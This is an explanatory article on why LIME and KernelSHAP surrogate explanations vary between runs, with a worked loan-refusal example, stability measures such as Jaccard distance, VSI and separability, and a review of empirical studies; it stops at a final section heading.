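# Why unstable explanations matter for debugging machine-learning models and for human-in-the-loop systems

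## What are surrogate explanations, and where do people rely on them?

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a borrower will default, which illness a patient has, or what animal a photograph shows. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read, so nobody can point to the part of a large neural network that caused a particular loan to be turned down.

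A surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model, which a person can read, to stand in for a complicated one, at least near the case being explained. A program makes altered copies of the input, records the complicated model's prediction for each copy, and fits the simpler model to those predictions. The user usually sees a short list of input features, each with a number called an *attribution*, which is how much that feature contributed to this one prediction.

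Two methods of this type dominate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which uses a scoring rule from game theory. A large part of their appeal is that anyone who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs can use them, without access to the model's internals.

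Both methods also depend on random sampling, so running either one twice on the same model and input may produce different lists. This is an example of *instability*, which is variation in an explanation caused by changes that should not matter to the reader, above all a change in the random seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws).

### A refused loan

An invented case makes the mechanics easier to follow. A bank has a model that takes 20 features of a loan application and estimates the probability of default. The average estimate across past applicants is 0.22. One applicant gets 0.62, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.50. Six of the 20 features matter here:

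| Feature | This applicant | Typical past applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, last 24 months | 2 | 0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 41% | 24% |
| Monthly income | €2,300 | €3,100 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 6 |
| Loan amount | €18,000 | €10,000 |
| Application channel | Broker | Branch |

The application channel is misleading because one careless broker sent the bank many bad loans during the years the training data cover, and the bank has since dropped that broker. So "came through a broker" predicts default in the old data but not in the applications the model will now score. A column like that is a *spurious feature*, and a developer would want to know whether the model relies on it. Income and debt share pose a different problem. Income is the denominator of the debt share, so a model can get much the same information from either.

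### How LIME works

For a table like the bank's, LIME works in six steps. The details below come from the original paper, the walk-through in *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), and the defaults in the LIME software library's documentation.

1. Sample around the input. This is the random step, and it contains two separate draws. LIME cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles, then creates 5,000 synthetic applicants by drawing a bin for every numerical feature and a category for every other one. The bank's model needs actual numbers, so LIME also draws a number from inside each chosen bin.
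2. Query the model. LIME sends each synthetic applicant to the bank's model and stores the predicted probability.
3. Weight by distance. LIME recodes each synthetic applicant as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the feature falls in the same bin or category as the real applicant's. Rows closer to the real applicant count for more. In the original formula the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight fades. With plain straight-line distance, a synthetic applicant who differs in k features has D² = k.
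4. Select features. A list of 20 is too long for most readers, so LIME keeps only K of them, ten by default. The 2016 paper did this with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero. The library's present default adds features one at a time when K is six or less, and otherwise keeps the features with the largest weights in a fit on all of them.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to the stored predictions, using only the selected features.
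6. Read off the coefficients. A coefficient of +0.12 on "debt share in the top quarter" means that being in that bin, compared with being outside it, raises the surrogate's estimate of default by 0.12.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

Here f is the model, x the input, and g a candidate surrogate. Each z is a synthetic input, z′ its zero-and-one version, and πₓ(z) its weight from step 3. L measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the model near x, and Ω penalises surrogates too complex for a person to read. The surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the model near x. The library reports this as the R² of the fit.

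For text, LIME deletes random words instead of drawing bins. For images, it greys out random patches. The library also adds another random step for images, because the algorithm that divides the picture into patches uses its own random seed.

The steps after step 1 are deterministic, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But step 4 can turn a small difference into a visible one. If income and debt share have nearly equal weights, a slightly different sample can put one on the *top-k list* (the k features with the largest attributions) and drop the other. The reader sees a feature disappear, even though its attribution may have changed only slightly.

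When Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, reran LIME on the same data point, different runs could select different features. The 2016 paper describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because the weights discount far-away samples. That reason seems insufficient, since the weights don't remove random variation among nearby samples. The library sets no random seed unless the user supplies one. Sokol and colleagues point out that fixing the seed is the only way to guarantee an identical explanation each time, though this doesn't ensure that the sample is a good one.

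### How KernelSHAP works

KernelSHAP starts from an old problem in game theory. Several players earn a payoff together; how much of it should each one get? The Shapley value is the average of what a player adds, taken over every order in which the players could have joined. For explanations, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

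Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of features that excludes feature i. The value v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from elsewhere.

A version of the bank's model with only two features, missed payments and the broker, shows how the method works. With nothing known about the applicant, the average prediction is 0.22. It rises to 0.44 with the missed payments alone, 0.30 with the broker alone, and 0.62 with both. Missed payments add 0.22 if they come first and 0.32 if they come second, for an average of 0.27. The broker adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, for an average of 0.13. The two attributions sum to 0.40, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

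Two features have four subsets. Twenty have more than a million, and the Shapley formula needs all of them. What Lundberg and Lee proved is that a weighted linear regression over subsets gives the same values, as long as each subset has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weights are very uneven. With 20 features, a subset containing a single feature gets 0.05, while a subset of ten gets about one millionth. The empty and the full subset get infinite weight, which in practice is a constraint: the attributions have to add up to the gap of 0.40.

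Running the regression on a sample of subsets reduces computation. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) describe drawing subsets at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, computing v for each, and solving the regression under the constraint. The result converges to the exact Shapley values as the number of samples grows, but with fewer samples it depends on which subsets were drawn. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) adds that the standard scheme samples with replacement, so the same subset can be drawn more than once.

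Computing v(S) is difficult because most models cannot accept an application with 14 blank fields. The SHAP library's documentation describes the usual workaround, which is to fill the absent features with values from a set of rows called the *background data* and average the predictions. This shortcut treats features as independent of one another, so it can pair this applicant's income of €2,300 with a debt share from someone earning three times as much.

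Randomness can enter KernelSHAP through the choice of feature subsets and, if the user draws the background rows at random, through the choice of those rows. How much the subset draw matters depends on the number of features. For M features, the SHAP library's default budget is 2M + 2,048 evaluations. With 11 features, that covers all 2,046 subsets that need computing, and a notebook from the SHAP project confirms that the explainer is exact when features are few. With 12 features, there are already 4,094 subsets. With the bank's 20, there are 1,048,574, and the budget of 2,088 covers about 0.2 percent of them. The help page for the R implementation, kernelshap's *Kernel SHAP*, states that values are exact for up to eight features, with respect to the chosen background data. A team that gets identical results every time on a six-column toy table therefore can't conclude that KernelSHAP will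 be stable on its 20-column table.

Since version 0.47, the Python library also keeps only ten features by default, so KernelSHAP now has a selection step much like LIME's.

### Five reasons an explanation can change

The literature uses "instability" loosely. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) define the stability problem as explanations that vary with small changes in the input, the sampling, repeated runs or the underlying model. They find such a broad definition uncomfortable because a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell which of these caused it. Not knowing the cause is most of the problem for anyone debugging a model. Five situations need separate names.

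**Reruns of one explainer on one model.** An analyst at the bank explains the refusal twice, with a different seed each time. The first top-three list has missed payments, debt share and the broker. The second has missed payments, income and years in job. The model and the applicant are the same, so the difference is pure *explainer noise*. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly: they ran LIME 100 times on one data point and counted how often each feature made the top three, a quantity known here as *selection frequency*. How far the attributions themselves move across such reruns is the *noise floor*. (It can be large or close to zero, depending on the model and the data.)

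A loan of €18,000 is large compared with the loans of all past applicants, but it may be ordinary among people who borrowed to buy a car. KernelSHAP will give the loan amount different attributions when these two groups are used as background data, and both can be correct because each describes a different comparison. A team that switched backgrounds on purpose should expect this, but a team that never chose one may be surprised. According to release notes from ModelOriented, which publishes the R package, the default is to draw 200 background rows at random when the user supplies none and the data are large enough. Changes in attributions caused by a new random draw from the same population are again explainer noise, even if the subset calculation is exact.

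When the bank retrains its model in the spring, the broker disappears from the list of features in the applicant's explanation. The new model may no longer rely on the broker channel, in which case the explanation should have changed. Or the broker may have been appearing in some explanations and not others even when the model stayed the same. Comparing one explanation from before the retraining with one from after can't show which happened.

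LIME and KernelSHAP can explain the same refusal differently even with unlimited samples. LIME's distance weights and penalty are chosen heuristically, and Lundberg and Lee show that those choices do not in general recover the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two weighting schemes and found that the choice significantly affects how credit for non-linear effects is divided among features. Two settings of LIME can also disagree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' synthetic examples, sampling ten times closer to the input highlighted a different set of features. Averaging more runs does not remove these disagreements, because they come from the choice of method and settings rather than from sampling noise.

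**Different explanations for similar inputs.** Two applicants whose debt shares differ by one percentage point get different lists. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) reports a similar experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in which minor changes to an image led LIME to select substantially different features. This case is probably the hardest of the five to interpret. If the bank's model has a sharp threshold at a debt share of 40 percent, it does treat 39 and 41 percent differently, and the explanations should differ. If the model is smooth there, the explainer is more likely the cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that LIME can be stable on linear models but is not always stable on non-linear ones, which is consistent with either interpretation.

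### What people do with the lists

The 2016 LIME paper already contains all three of the uses that matter here, each with an experiment or an example.

Developers use surrogate explanations to look for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the pictures a second time may account for some of the gain, but is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 12 to 25. The fault was also easy to find, because one spurious feature drove nearly every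 prediction. The bank's broker column, one modest influence among 20, would be harder to detect.

A reviewer has to decide one case, normally with one explanation of it, and isn't interested in the model itself. In the paper's example, a doctor's model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. A loan officer who can overturn the refusal is in the same position.

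Annotators can use surrogate explanations to correct a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but only 57.3 percent on web pages about the same subjects, because it had learned from email headers and the names of frequent posters. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words to remove. The researchers deleted those words, retrained, and passed each new classifier to five more workers. After three rounds there were 250 classifiers. Performance on the web pages improved, and each classifier took under 11 minutes of human time. When the researchers chose posts whose explanations together covered many important words, workers removed about 200 words on average.

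Reviewing and annotating are both done in *human-in-the-loop systems*, in which a person reviews, decides on or corrects a model's outputs. A misleading explanation given to a loan officer harms one applicant, but if it misleads an annotator, the annotator's correction goes into the next version of the model and affects everyone it scores.

There is decent evidence that the lists contain real information. On classifiers simple enough for the researchers to know which features each one used, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features on average. That test used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the LIME library's current default for tabular data.

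### Are LIME and SHAP still in use?

People use surrogate explanations in both research and practice, though the evidence for practical use is weaker. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original paper on LIME, a surrogate method, by January 2025. Citations measure academic interest, and many of those papers presumably mention LIME only in passing.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry and universities, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME, the two most common types of explanation in the group. Most wanted to justify a model's output to users, clients or regulators, and several wanted to debug. One described projects in insurance and finance where the methods helped show why a model was "accepting or rejecting a claim".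 Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their needs.

The interviews don't show that instability explains that last number. The interviewees complained about computing costs, poorly maintained software, explanations that clients could not follow, and the lack of an agreed way to judge whether an explanation is good. The study does not list variation between runs as a challenge. Such variation may rarely cause trouble, or people who run an explainer only once may never see it. Because the researchers recruited people with experience in explainability, the sample cannot show how common these tools are among developers in general.

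Some of the interviewees thought large language models were too big to query as many times as the usual methods require. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapt the methods in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, computes Shapley-style attributions for models that write or summarise code. It splits the prompt into meaningful parts, removes different combinations of them, and measures how much the output changes. Grouping words into parts leaves fewer combinations to test. A prompt of 200 tokens (word fragments) might have only eight parts, and so 256 combinations. When there are still too many, FeatureSHAP samples combinations at random, as KernelSHAP does.

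To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers inserted nonsense sentences into prompts and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense an average of 1 to 5 percent of the total attribution, while random scoring gave it 16 to 19 percent. The researchers also surveyed 37 software engineers and academics from their own network, who found the attributions useful for judging the models' output. Neither result shows whether a second run would produce the same attributions.

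The bank's loan model gives the same probability every time it receives the same application, so any difference between two runs of the explainer must come from the explainer. A language model, however, can write different code in response to the same prompt. Vitale and colleagues removed most of that variation by setting their models to pick the most likely next token at every step. Developers who use such a model at its ordinary settings cannot tell by rerunning the explainer alone whether a difference comes from the explainer or the model.

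## How much do explanations vary, and why?

Two runs of an explainer can give almost the same attributions but rank the features differently. Suppose that with unlimited samples, debt share would get an attribution of 0.10 for the refused applicant and income would get 0.08. A real run uses a limited sample, so each attribution has some error. Assume the standard error, the typical size of that error, is 0.02 for both features, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

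The gap between the two attributions then averages 0.02, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028. Income overtakes debt share when chance shrinks the gap by more than 0.02, or 0.71 standard errors, which happens in about 24 percent of runs. Two runs disagree on the order about 36 percent of the time, since either one can have it wrong.

More samples make swaps in the ranking rarer, but slowly. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so sixteen times as many samples cut it to a quarter, 0.005, and lower the swap rate to about 0.2 percent. If the true attributions were exactly equal, the order would stay random however many samples were used.

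### Where does the variation come from?

Each run of LIME draws new synthetic applicants. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, work out how far the coefficients should move as a result. Leaving aside the penalty that LIME's final regression puts on large coefficients, their variance is

s² (XᵀWX)⁻¹

Here X holds the synthetic applicants, W holds their distance weights, and s² measures how far the bank model's predictions scatter around the surrogate's fit. The variance falls with more samples and rises when the model curves sharply near the applicant, because a linear surrogate fits poorly there and s² increases. If the surrogate can match the model exactly, s² is zero and every set of samples gives the same coefficients. This probably explains why LIME's explanations tend to be more stable for linear models.

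The kernel width, σ in LIME's weighting formula, affects both the noise and the explanation itself. With a narrow kernel, only a few synthetic applicants carry much weight, so the fit depends heavily on which ones LIME drew. A wide kernel uses more of the sample but describes a larger region, where the model may behave differently than it does close to the applicant. Sampling farther from the input has an effect similar to widening the kernel. In a synthetic example from Zhang and colleagues, a decision tree splits the data into six groups, each with its own three important features. LIME's default sampling mostly picked up the features that separate the groups, while sampling closer to the input found the three that mattered in the input's own group.

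A bad kernel width can also make LIME unreliable on real loan data. Visani and colleagues ran it ten times on one borrower, using a model trained on data from Italian lenders. The explanations were consistent with one choice of kernel width and penalty, but varied widely between runs with a poor choice. They also tried a model with 100 features. With so many dimensions, all points are about equally far apart, so the kernel could not separate near points from far ones, and almost every feature got a similar, low coefficient. When coefficients are this close, a small error can more easily change the order of the features.

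With feature selection, a feature that would otherwise only drop in rank can disappear from the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested KernelSHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, keeping ten features per explanation, as the library now does by default. Two runs on the same patient shared roughly five of their ten features. The top three differed in 78 to 84 percent of comparisons, and in most of those cases at least one top-three feature from one run was missing from the other run's ten.

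For KernelSHAP, a new random set of background rows also changes every v(S) a little, and the attributions move with it.

LIME sorts numeric features into quartile bins by default, which users may not realize. With binning off, the coefficient for a feature such as debt share becomes a slope. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME both ways on a model that predicts income from census data. The surrogate's median R² was about 0.62 with bins and 0.55 without. Neither fit is very good, and a user who reran LIME at only one setting would not see that the other gives different numbers.

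Retraining can also change explanations, because it changes the model itself. When two features carry much the same information, training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If one model relies more on income and an equally accurate one relies more on debt share, a faithful ranking has to either change between them or leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

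The paper's example is a credit model with income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time. How unequal the two attributions become depends on the kind of model. In gradient boosting, each new decision tree builds on the ones before. In an idealised version, the feature that the first tree happens to pick gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 2.8 times. For Lasso, the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. In random forests, the two attributions become more equal as the number of trees grows.

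Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their rankings average attributions over many cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often one applicant's list would change. SHAP describes each model correctly, so the instability comes from differences between the models rather than noise in the explainer.

### How to measure the difference between two explanations

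The two top-three lists for the refused applicant in the previous section could have come from attributions like these:

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Debt share | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Broker channel | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Years in job | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Loan amount | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Other 14 features together | 0.03 | 0.03 |

No attribution changed by more than 0.02 between runs, but two of the top three features changed. The runs therefore look similar when compared by attribution values but different when compared by their top three features.

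*Top-k overlap* is the share of the top-k list that two runs have in common. *Jaccard distance* compares the shared features with all the features that appear in either list. If A and B are the two sets of top-k features, then

top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The runs share only one of their three features, missed payments, so the overlap is 1/3. The two lists contain five distinct features in total, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

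*Euclidean distance* ignores rank and adds up the changes in the attributions:

D = √ Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ′)²

Four attributions changed by 0.02 each, so D = √(4 × 0.02²) = 0.04. That looks small next to the attributions' total of 0.40.

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the lists at every depth, giving more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹ oₗ + pᵈ o_d

Here oₗ is the overlap of the two top-l lists, d is the number of features, the sum runs over l from 1 to d, and p sets how slowly the weight falls as l grows. Hwang and colleagues use p = 1 − 1/d, which spreads the weight over the whole ranking. Another common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, averages this correlation over all pairs of runs.

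If the other 14 features keep their order, the measures give:

| Measure | Runs A and B | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 − RBO | 0.06 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.04 | 0 |

A team that tracked only the Spearman correlation would conclude that almost nothing had changed, even though a loan officer who reads three features would see two new ones.

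Visani and colleagues designed a pair of indices specifically for repeated LIME runs. The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) is the average overlap over all pairs among m runs:

VSI = [ 2 / (m(m − 1)) ] Σ |Fₐ ∩ F_b| / k

where Fₐ is the set of k features in run a. Suppose a third run lists missed payments, debt share and income. The three pairs of runs share one, two and two features, so the VSI is (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56.

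The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) checks the numbers instead of the names. For each feature, it takes the 95 percent confidence interval of the coefficient in every run that selected the feature, and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap:

CSI = average over features of (overlapping pairs / all pairs)

LIME's coefficients can vary a lot between runs and still get a high CSI, because the index checks whether their confidence intervals overlap, and noisier coefficients get wider intervals. If LIME's standard errors are right, two 95 percent confidence intervals around the same true value overlap more than 99 percent of the time, whether the standard error is 0.002 or 0.2. The index can still catch coefficients that vary more than LIME's standard errors predict.

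### How often does the top of a KernelSHAP list change?

Hwang and colleagues measured this on four public datasets: 45,000 borrowers (10 features), 988 German loan applicants (16 features), the incomes of 45,960 Americans (8 features), and 392 patients tested for diabetes (8 features). They trained five kinds of model on each, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

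The experiment varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately. One set of runs retrained the model with new seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed, while the other kept the trained model and drew new background rows. Each case had five runs, giving ten pairs to compare, and each run used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing new background rows did, while on the two large ones the new rows had the larger effect. This would make sense if randomness in training strongly affects a model trained on a few hundred rows but not one trained on tens of thousands.

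A Jaccard distance of 0.5 is hard to judge by itself, so the researchers built randomized baselines to compare it with. For rankings, they started from one shared order and shuffled it with a Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor for each pair of features out of order. For Euclidean distance, they divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. They then counted how many pairs of runs differed by more than the lowest baseline.

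The share of pairs above the baseline rounded to zero in every case when measured by Euclidean distance. When measured by top-three Jaccard distance, using the FT-Transformer and randomly drawn backgrounds, the share was 24 percent for the income data, 28 percent for the German loans, 30 percent for diabetes and 49 percent for the 45,000 borrowers.

Hwang and colleagues correctly conclude that Euclidean distance can hide instability, but their Euclidean baseline is also less strict than their Jaccard baseline. For a model with 20 features, their formula gives a lowest Euclidean baseline of about 0.13. Runs A and B above are only 0.04 apart, so they would count as stable even though they share only one of their top three features. The Jaccard baseline is lower than the smallest possible change, so any new feature in the top three counts as instability. The percentages are best read as how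 often the top three changed.

A change in the top three could be a trivial swap between third and fourth place, so the researchers also looked at the leading feature. The figures below are again for the FT-Transformer with random backgrounds.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| German loans | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
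| 45,000 borrowers | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes are lower down the list. For the borrowers, a second run of KernelSHAP would often have given a different main reason for a prediction.

For one German applicant, the explanation varied widely over five runs, even though the model's predicted probability of a bad loan was 0.94 every time. Savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history each made the top three features in three runs, loan duration in two and existing credits in one. Some pairs of runs had no top-three feature in common. The attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. This applicant is far from typical, since in the median case in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

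A confident prediction, such as the 0.94, can also have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). For the 45,000 borrowers, however, several models' confident predictions had less stable explanations than their uncertain ones. A likely reason is that only 6.7 percent of those borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. If a model gives someone a risk of 3 percent and the average is 6.7 percent, ten features have to account for a gap of less than 4 percentage points. Their attributions will tend to be small and close together, so a little noise can reorder them.

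Using more background rows makes the explanations more stable. For the borrowers, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49 to 19 percent. The same sixteenfold increase helped far more in the example of 0.10 and 0.08, presumably because many borrowers have features whose attributions are closer together than those two. More rows also take more computing time, and even with 100, one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

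K-Means produces repeatable lists with less computation. It groups the training rows into clusters and uses one representative of each cluster as background, so reruns barely differ. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with a reference that used all the training rows, and found that repeatable explanations could still be far from it. With a decision tree trained on the borrowers, 89 percent of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the reference, compared with 6 percent of those that used random rows. The decision-tree figures are the safest because, for some neural networks, the model's own output differed between the sampled and full-data runs. The K-Means lists aren't necessarily wrong, since they use a different comparison group. But a user who wanted the average over real past borrowers would repeatedly get the wrong list, with no variation to warn them.

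### Which changes are larger than rerun noise?

A developer usually wants to know whether a change to the data or the model has altered an explanation. Patel shows why this requires a noise floor, a measure of how much explanations vary when nothing has changed. The experiment used a random forest that uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, for six conditions in total. Patel then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions in each condition, with LIME's own binning switched off.

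Patel measured the noise floor by rerunning each explainer with new seeds on the original ages. The median change in age's share of the total attribution was 0.09 percentage points for KernelSHAP and 0.44 for LIME.

Binning changed KernelSHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across all six conditions. LIME's attribution changed by more than its noise floor in only two conditions, both with three bins. LIME's change was about equal to its noise floor in one condition and smaller in the other three. Without the noise floor for comparison, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of binning.

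The noise floor is so low that a factor of 59 corresponds to a change of only about 0.02 in probability, or 5 percent of the total attribution. Comparing a change to the noise floor shows whether it is distinguishable from noise, but readers still have to decide whether it is big enough to matter.

The change also did not come from a flaw in the explainer. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning the ages in this way is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with a binned age against a background of binned ages. The model received a different input, so a different explanation may well be correct. But the usual checks of predicted class and accuracy would have missed the change. With three equal-width bins, accuracy hardly changed, and 94 percent of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in KernelSHAP's age attribution larger than 95 percent of the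 rerun changes.

The rankings hardly moved either. The median Spearman correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both explainers, and the median top-three overlap was 1.00 in every condition. For LIME, two reruns on unchanged data agreed less, with a median correlation of 0.944. The reruns used different random draws, while Patel gave the original and binned versions the same seed, so this difference doesn't mean that binning made LIME steadier.

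### Why did one study find unstable rankings and the other stable ones?

The headline results come from different tests. Hwang and colleagues changed the seed and examined the ranking. Patel's ranking result comes from changing the ages with the seed fixed, which removes most of the explainer noise. Patel's rerun test for KernelSHAP is closer to what Hwang and colleagues did, and its rankings were very stable, with a median correlation of 0.997.

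Even the rerun tests seem to measure different sources of noise. Patel describes using a background of 40 rows and drawing new random subsets of features for each seed, but does not mention redrawing the rows. Hwang and colleagues redrew the rows every time. Their data on 45,000 borrowers had ten features, which form only 1,024 subsets. KernelSHAP could evaluate all of them, so the rows were the only source of noise. If Patel's rows did stay the same, that test left out the source of the instability in the borrowers' explanations.

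A third experiment supports this. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP 50 times per case with the same background data, and on a diabetes dataset the attributions were practically identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues also used diabetes data but drew new background rows for each run, and the top three features changed in 30 percent of pairs of runs. The two studies used different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the fixed background is the obvious explanation for why SHAP's attributions barely changed in the first.

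How much explanations vary also depends on the model and the data. Patel studied one random forest, while the highest figures above come from a neural network and from a dataset where most attributions are probably small.

Finally, Patel reports medians, while Hwang and colleagues report how often something changed. If the top three changes in 49 percent of comparisons, it stays the same in 51 percent, so the median overlap is 1.00. Patel's statistic would therefore have indicated perfect stability for the 45,000 borrowers too. Patel writes that the top of the ranking never moves, but the median can be 1.00 even when the top changes in almost half of the cases.

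### Are some explainers or models steadier than others?

Conti and colleagues propose a measure that builds directly on the rank-flip problem. They run an explainer many times and estimate a distribution of attributions for each feature. The *separability* of two features is the distance between their distributions p and q:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with the same standard error σ and centres Δ apart, it becomes

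d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Attributions of 0.10 and 0.08 with standard errors of 0.02 give a separability of 0.55. Sixteen times as many samples raise it to 0.98. An explanation is *k-stable* if every pair among its top k features reaches a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. So the number k tells a reader how far down the list the order can be trusted.

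The study tested LIME and SHAP on 50 cases from each of four datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's ranking of features was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for every case in the customer-churn and diabetes data, 96 percent of cases in the mobile-phone price data, and 74 percent in the heart-disease data. The fixed background probably makes SHAP look more reliable here than it is. A high score also doesn't make an explanation correct, since an explainer that returned the same arbitrary numbers every time would be perfectly k-stable.

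SHAP is sometimes less stable than LIME. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explain predictions made from event logs of business and hospital processes. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with ten seeds on 22 datasets, then computed the VSI on the smallest set of top-ranked events that reproduced the prediction. With a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets and scored between 0.23 and 1.00 on the other 10. Its three lowest scores, all below 0.35, came from logs with more than 300 event types, where LIME scored between 0.77 and 0.83.

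LIME's stability also depended on the model. On one dataset, its VSI was 0.36 for the neural network and 0.93 for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Yaacov and colleagues used only ten cases per dataset, so the individual scores are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that has found LIME stable on one model should test it again on each new model.

Some explanations are very stable. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup post about encryption, and the same three relevant words came up in every run. They also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, among them race and age. The researchers took this as a reason to investigate the fairness of COMPAS further. Repeatable lists are at least a reasonable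 starting point for that, although they describe the random forest rather than COMPAS.

All of these tests look at explanations of single predictions. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied *global* interpretations, which rank features by their importance to a model as a whole. They split each dataset at random into training and test rows 100 times, trained new models on each split and compared the rankings. They left out LIME because it explains single cases, but included Shapley values summed over the training data. Since every split changes the training rows and the model, the results mix real differences between models with any noise from the explainer. The results are most relevant to a developer who compares importance rankings before and after retraining.

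The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. No method gave the most stable rankings on every dataset. On one genetics dataset, rankings from a random forest, with features scored by shuffling each one in turn, had an agreement above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method stayed below 0.3. Gan and colleagues also found that on most datasets, the more accurate methods did not give more stable rankings. High test accuracy is therefore no reason to expect a model's most important features to stay at the top after retraining.

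## How does an unstable explanation mislead someone debugging a model?

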